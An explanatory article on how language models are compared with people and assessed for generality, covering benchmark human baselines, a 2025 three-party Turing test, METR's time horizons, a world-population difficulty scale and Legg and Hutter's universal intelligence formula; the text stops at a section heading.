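# Human-level performance and general problem-solving ability as measures of language models

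## What do "human-level" and "general" mean when said of a language model?

A language model is a computer system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text, and often from images and code, and uses them to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers also run the models as agents, whose output triggers actions such as a web search or a change to a file. Descriptions of what these systems can do often use the terms "human-level" and "general". "Human-level" describes how a system's performance compares with that of people. "General" describes the range of problems a system can solve, which doesn't depend on a comparison with people. Writers often treat the two as the same, partly because "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has carried both meanings from its early years.

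### Benchmarks, human baselines and percentiles

Researchers usually measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GLUE, an early and simple example, has nine tasks, and its successor SuperGLUE has eight. The tasks include judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising a paraphrase, and checking grammar. A score of 85% means little on its own, so the makers of a benchmark often give the same tasks to a group of people, whose score is called the human baseline. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, these people were not experts. By September 2022, 20 models had outscored them, according to *Beyond rating scales*, a paper on language models in psychological assessment. These models scored higher than non-experts at sorting and comparing short texts, but the result doesn't show how well they would do at other tasks.

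A single-number baseline also hides how much people differ from each other. Percentiles account for these differences by showing where a system ranks among people. A system's percentile is the percentage of people in a sample whom it outperforms, so a model that scores higher than 700 of 1,000 people on a reasoning test is at the 70th percentile. The 50th percentile is the median, which represents the typical member of the sample.

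*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a model with a large, representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These people would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Researchers would then work out the model's percentile for each of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and present the scores separately as a "cognitive profile" instead of combining them into one total. This is still a plan. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems and, according to the paper, good tests are still missing for much of what researchers would need to measure, including attention and learning.

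The condition about tools matters because a model in use nearly always comes with a harness, the software that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for that gain to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use.

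### Average, able and general

With these terms it is possible to pull apart three questions that "human-level" and "general" tend to blur:

- Does the model do as well as an average person? This is the average-person comparison, and the natural mark for it is the median of a broad sample.
- Does the model do as well as a very able person? This is the expert comparison. The mark may be a very high percentile of a broad sample, or the score of people with training in the task.
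- Does the model solve problems across the board, including kinds that it has not met?

A pocket calculator is better at long multiplication than the average person and nearly any expert, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. A benchmark consisting only of arithmetic problems would correctly place it far above human level.

An eye surgeon would pass a comparison with experts in eye surgery but fail one in tax law, where she may know no more than a layperson. Most people would still call her a general problem solver, because she can also plan journeys, settle quarrels and learn to use a new phone. Her generality comes from the range of ordinary tasks she can manage, and her skill in surgery adds little to it.

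An assistant could also do every simple task it is given, such as adding up a bill, shortening a letter or finding a train, but never solve a problem that would take a capable adult more than a few minutes. It would look hopeless compared with experts, but it would be more dependable than most people on the simple tasks.

The assistant shows why the question about problem solving has two parts. One part is capability, or how difficult the problems are that a system can solve. The other is generality, or how completely it solves the problems up to a given difficulty, without gaps. The assistant has low capability and high generality. A single total can hide the difference. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The assistant solves all the easy tasks and scores 50. A patchier system solves 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and it scores 50 as well. If the average person also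 gets 50, both systems are "human-level" on this benchmark, though only one of them is safe to leave alone with easy work and only the other will ever crack a hard problem. (Formal measures of generality exist, and they do not need the average person's score at all.)

Cognitive profiles partly separate these cases. In Burnell and colleagues' scheme, a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half of the human sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in it. The calculator could approach these levels only on a narrow part of reasoning. But a profile only ranks a system against humans on each faculty, so it does not cover problems that no human in the sample could solve.

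### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He worried about a military economy that could run without people. He therefore defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can take a person's place. Gubrud thought that AI would probably develop in unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence.

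A few years later the phrase arose again, independently. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. The book defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built.

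Goertzel and Pennachin's definition doesn't mention people. It requires variety and learning but leaves the level open ("reasonable", "complex"). Gubrud's definition depends on whether a system can do what would otherwise need a person. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Software that came with every skill that industry and armies now use, but could never learn another, would replace people throughout Gubrud's list and still fail the requirement to learn. A modest system that keeps learning to solve unfamiliar problems, each a little complex, might satisfy Goertzel and Pennachin's definition without being able to replace an engineer.

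The idea of general AI was never completely separate from the comparison with people. Goertzel describes the book as one about AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". He also liked that the name echoed the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. But he saw a weakness in the word "general", because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, so none can be totally general and generality has to be a matter of degree. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's first chapter, looks back at an earlier program called the General Problem Solver and finds that its rigid method limited the kinds of problem it could handle.

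Definitions of AGI have multiplied since then, and they still differ over whether the bar is a person, a breadth of ability or both.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known comparison between machines and people is much older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

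Turing chose written questions because they could cover almost any field of human activity. His examples ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. A slow and slightly wrong reply is what one would expect from a person. The game therefore differs from a test of problem solving, since a machine that gave the right sum at once would reveal that it was a machine. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would likewise be given away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. On this view, success in the game should count for a great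 deal even though failure proves little about a machine.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report a 2025 experiment that closely followed the standard version of the Turing test. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Jones and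 Bergen delayed the machines' messages so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Two of the language models, GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, played under two sets of instructions. In the plain version, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, with the plain instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a script of simple rules. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

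| Machine | Instructions | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Careless interrogators could produce such a result by accident, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators did spot ELIZA, which suggests they were paying some attention. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three out of four games, well above the passing mark. The effect held in a repeat with longer, 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. GPT-5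 (OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then) won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, both with the persona, against 17% for ELIZA. Turing's own forecast set a lower bar than 50%, and even the plain versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it when the two groups were combined.

These numbers are weak evidence of problem-solving ability. GPT-4o and ELIZA, at the bottom of the table, did about equally well, although GPT-4o can write a working program or explain a proof and ELIZA can do neither. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Adding a paragraph about slang and shyness roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, but is unlikely to have made the model any better at mathematics.

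The interrogators also asked for little problem solving. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model could seem more human by hiding what it knew. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, whereas Turing seems to have had mathematical and logical ability in mind. The paper itself concludes that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

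The result still reflects a real ability, because the model had to follow an unscripted conversation, keep up a character and answer whatever came. Each time it won, it beat a real person who was trying to be believed, and ELIZA's tricks had little success. In this average-person comparison, the best model beat ordinary people. The people had no character to play, however, and Jones and Bergen allow that they might have drawn level if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The experiment included no expert comparison, and it provides almost no evidence about the range of problems that GPT-4.5 could solve.

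Even as a measure of humanlikeness, the result applies to a particular setting. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, treats it as evidence of a generic likeness, in text, over minutes, before judges who are strangers. Other judges might do better, but it is unclear which ones. Earlier experiments found that people who knew language models well were harder to fool, but Jones and Bergen found that such people had no consistent advantage. Machines may be better judges than people. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, from conversation to naming colours, with both human and AI judges. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), human judges often could not tell the models' answers from people's, while simple machine-learning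 programs did far better with the same kind of material.

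## Which people is the model compared with, and how much does the choice matter?

### MMLU and its two baselines

In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a benchmark of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and some come from practice material for real exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two human scores for comparison. Workers without specialist training, recruited and paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts is 89.8%. GPT-3 was therefore about nine points above one group and 46 points below the other, so "above human level" and "below human level" were both accurate descriptions of it.

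A model that scored 60% would also beat the workers and fall short of the experts. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25% on average, and the gaps are clearer after correcting for this. Suppose that a person or model answers a fraction *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. The average score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The workers' 34.5% corresponds to a *k* of about 13%, a score of 60% to 47%, and the expert score to 86%. The model's *k* would be between three and four times the workers', but only a little over half the experts'.

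The workers' score is the closest MMLU comes to a comparison with the average person, but it isn't a very good one. People who do paid tasks online are not a broad sample of the population, and most of the test covers subjects that people have to study. Someone who has never studied chemistry mostly has to guess on the chemistry questions, however well they reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score of 89.8% from the exams behind the questions. Where they could, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Elsewhere they made what they call "an educated guess". Different people reach the 95th percentile in medicine and in law, so the 89.8% describes a panel of specialists who each answer only in their own field.

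No single specialist would come close to 89.8%. Suppose a doctor scores 87% on ten medical and biological subjects and matches the Mechanical Turk workers on the other 47. If every subject counts equally, she averages 43.7%, almost exactly GPT-3's score in 2020. A real doctor would also know some history and mathematics, but to reach 89.8% she would have to perform like a specialist in nearly every subject.

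*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models scored around 90% on tests like MMLU by late 2024. They matched the imaginary panel and almost certainly had far broader exam knowledge than any individual. Neither comparison is much use to a patient, who needs to know how well the model and a doctor would each do on the medical questions.

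### GPQA: experts and skilled outsiders

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tests real experts in their own fields rather than relying on an imaginary panel. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average.

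The non-experts' 34% on GPQA is almost the same as the Mechanical Turk workers' score on MMLU, and again not far above guessing. But the Mechanical Turk workers had no special training, while the GPQA non-experts were able people working outside their own subject. A model that scored 50% on GPQA would fall short of the experts but beat a group that would count as highly capable in most other settings.

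Developers usually report scores on a harder subset, GPQA Diamond. It contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. These people's scores on the subset aren't a fair baseline, because the selection largely fixes them in advance and widens the gap between experts and outsiders. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. Romero and colleagues put experts at about 70% and the best models, as of April 2026, at 85–88%. On this test, then, the best models score higher than experts who each had to answer questions in only one science.

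### EuroExec: experts who wrote the questions

Experts still outperform models in some recent comparisons, particularly on questions that ask for advice and have no answer key. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 people with experience of European business wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should cover. For a question about a German company's staffing decision, the checklist might include consulting the works council. Experts then graded anonymous answers from six models. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least three out of five for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

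The strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the weakest model, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. The human experts solved 92.4%.

Part of this gap comes from how Arnal and colleagues chose the people and the questions. The human answers cover only 33 questions and came from the people who wrote those questions and their checklists. The writers had to rewrite each item, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This process selected questions that were hard for a language model, but nobody removed questions that people found easy.

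The detailed scores fit this explanation. The experts averaged 4.33 out of five on general quality, slightly above Fable 5's 4.14, but they scored 94.9% on the checklist, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5. Their lead is largest on the measure where having written the checklist helps most. Still, graders who didn't know which answers were human ranked the expert's answer above every model's 74% of the time, so the checklist probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

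A better test would give the same questions to other experts in the field. They would probably do worse than the authors, because even the graders often disagreed. Agreement between graders was only 0.34 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means that two graders ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Testing ordinary managers as well would show how the models compare with typical performance in the job. EuroExec has no such group, so a model that solves 56.9% of the questions could be much worse or much better than the average manager.

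### Common faults in human baselines

EuroExec is not unusual in this respect. Romero and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which found human baselines that used small samples, recruited whoever was easy to reach, gave people and models different test questions, or did not report uncertainty.

These faults can change a baseline considerably. The experts' score of 92.4% on EuroExec is based on 33 questions, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of about nine percentage points either way. That margin is too small to threaten the experts' lead over Fable 5, but a five-point lead could be due to chance.

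The comparison also depends on how much time people have and which tools they can use. In the reasoning test of the UK Biobank, a large British health study, people have two minutes for 13 questions, so a model that matched their scores might not match the same people given half an hour. GPQA's non-experts could use the web, while the models in EuroExec had no tools or files. Whether such differences are unfair depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants to know if a model can replace an office worker should give both the tools the worker normally uses.

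Publishing the conditions would at least let readers judge the comparison. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models in chemistry and biology, developers would state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers would also report any differences between the human test and the model's test. Those with no human baseline would have to explain why one was not appropriate or feasible.

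### A scale based on the world population

Better reporting still leaves every benchmark with its own group of people. Romero and colleagues propose to refer all tests to the same group, the population of the whole world. They express the difficulty of a question by the share of people who would answer it correctly. If that share is *p*, the level of the question is

*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that a single person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. Each step up means that ten times fewer people succeed. This spreads out the top of the range, where percentiles are cramped: the 99th and 99.9th percentiles look close together but are a full level apart.

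Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on such questions. Romero and colleagues therefore begin with five sets of questions for which human results exist, including school tests, the UK Biobank test and ICAR (a free collection of reasoning puzzles). They then have a language model estimate how everyone else would do.

One question comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Students are given a formula that links the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and must work out how fast he walks if each step is 0.8 metres long. In the PISA sample, 19% of students got it right. The researchers gave the language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and had it estimate the percentage of all living people who would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness. If the estimate were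 5%, the question would be at level 1.3.

A language model also rated how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The designers of these scales had assumed a base of about 10 for all of them, meaning that each step up makes success about 10 times rarer. Romero and colleagues compared the ratings with the estimated success rates and got very different bases. They found a base of about 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, about 5 for knowledge and about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. On these figures, three steps up the volume scale make success more than 30,000 times rarer, while three steps up the spatial scale only halve it. Reaching "level 4" could therefore be much rarer among people on one scale than on another. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues find that current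 models stand higher, relative to people, on knowledge than on other abilities.

The results depend on how well a language model can predict the performance of untested people. Romero and colleagues checked this with a simpler task. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or the students of one country, and had them predict the rate for the whole sample, which the researchers knew. The table compares these predictions with a method that uses no language model and assumes the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. Errors are average distances from the true rate, in percentage points. The correlation shows how well the predictions follow the true differences between questions, with 1 as a perfect match.

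| Test | Error with a language model | Error without one | Correlation with a language model | Correlation without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models cut the error by roughly a third or more. On TIMSS, which covers students in dozens of countries, three of the five models had larger errors than the method without a model, and all five were worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. The predictions correlated moderately with the true values (about 0.59) in a cluster made up mostly of Western and English-speaking countries, such as the United States, England and Australia. In another cluster, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02.

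This is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent everyone. Even the good result on ICAR came from an easier test. Most participants in its main sample were students, about three quarters lived in the United States, and the average age was 26. Predicting that whole group's results from some of its members is much easier than predicting how farmers in their sixties on another continent would do. Romero and colleagues could not test their predictions for the world population, because no true figures exist to check them against. They expect better models and data to reduce the errors. That may happen, but for now the levels are closer to educated guesses than to measurements.

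Even a perfect estimate would leave open who should count. The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so a model could reach its average more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. The Google DeepMind proposal to sample adults with at least an upper secondary education would set a higher bar. Romero and colleagues reply that the population only fixes the unit, much as an agreed length fixes the metre. Once the scale exists, researchers can use it to compare doctors, schoolchildren or models. This is a good answer, but it works only if researchers can accurately convert results from each test to the common scale.

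### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually takes much less time.

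METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

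*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *b* is 1, for example, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The same curve produces both numbers. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that getting better at very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower a model's 80% horizon.

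In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, which came out that August, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

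METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results in November. The results cover more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, and the article gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

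### Whose hours?

Like percentages, time horizons depend on the comparison group, because an hour is the same for everyone but the number of hours a task takes depends on who is doing it. METR compares models with experts. Its horizons have no average-person version, since most adults could not finish a difficult programming task in any amount of time.

Even professionals differ widely in how long they take. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual professionals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would become about 5 hours or about 28. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it averages the times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.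 Accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%.

The growth rate changed much less. In every version of the reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all human times are too short by the same factor, all horizons are too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the growth rate more. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

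For most of its longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, METR has only estimated how long people take. In the version of the collection that METR (2026) released in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that the human sample as a whole is far too small and too close to METR's own circle, and that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. The criticism of the sample is a good reason to distrust a precise number of hours, but a weaker reason to doubt that models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023, because the horizons have grown by far more than a factor of two or three.

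The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for models. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems, but above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

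A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail consistently on some two-hour tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A typical professional may well fail some of these tasks too, but probably not the same ones.

Time horizons estimated from real work are shorter than those from METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours in October, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for a model released in February. Naam,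 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while research at a company is messier. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The people whose times are used probably differ too. METR says its human times are those of a newcomer, such as a new employee or a freelance contractor, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a three-hour task there might take a contractor two days, most of it spent learning how the company's code works.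 An agent that completed the task would get credit for three hours of work on OpenAI's scale and two days on METR's.

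## How can generality be measured without comparing the model with people?

A percentile depends on which people were sampled, and a time horizon depends on which professionals did the tasks. Some researchers have therefore tried to define general ability from the problems alone. The best-known attempt is a formula that adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate. A later, more practical method plots a system's success against task difficulty and derives measures of capability and generality from the curve.

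### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can be described this way. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice the pattern and change its guess.

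The universal intelligence of an agent is the sum of its results in all environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence.
- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
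- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

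Mathematicians call this kind of complexity Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has very little of it, because a short program can print the whole string. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Someone who answered 58 would be marked wrong even though the answer is mathematically valid.

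The formula gives a low score to a specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. Chess is only one environment, with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue would earn little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and how much reward followed. Nine times out of ten the program repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's.

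Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric". Its formula doesn't refer to people, its environments aren't school subjects or jobs, and its scale isn't based on a sample of people. An agent's score also doesn't depend on how other agents do. A person could be one of the agents, but Legg and Hutter leave open how well a person would do. Much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and that specialisation would be of little use in most of these environments.

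Universal intelligence is a single total, so it mixes capability with generality. Its weights also don't reflect difficulty, because an extremely complex environment can be trivially easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a test. They suggest that a test could try the agent in a finite number of environments, each a randomly generated program. Legg and Veness (2011) take up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

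### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language has a built-in command for chess, a description of chess takes a few bits, while a language without one might need thousands. The definition of *K* therefore requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs.

Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of an environment by at most the length of that program, which is the same for all environments. This limit is useful for very complex objects, where a few extra bits hardly matter. But each extra bit in *K* halves an environment's weight, so a translation program of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

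Changing each environment's complexity by only two bits can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while agent B earns 0.1 and 0.9. If the first environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the second has 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores 0.116 across the two and B scores 0.041. On a machine that swaps the two complexities, the scores swap too.

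Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it can be large. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They construct an environment in which AIXI's usual first move leads to "hell", where the reward is always zero, and any other first move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum. On some other reference machine, this environment has almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to zero, while agents that start differently score close to one.

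The same method works in the other direction. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and the paper calls them unnatural. No sensible person would choose one to test a language model. But to exclude them in a principled way, researchers need a rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones, and they haven't found one. One attempt tried to derive a stable set of weights for universal machines from how easily they imitate each other, but no stable set exists. Researchers could instead accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore replaces the choice of a human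 comparison group with the choice of a machine.

Some critics also question the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple ones more weight. The simplest environments may not be the most common or the most important for a system to handle.

### Capability and generality from one curve

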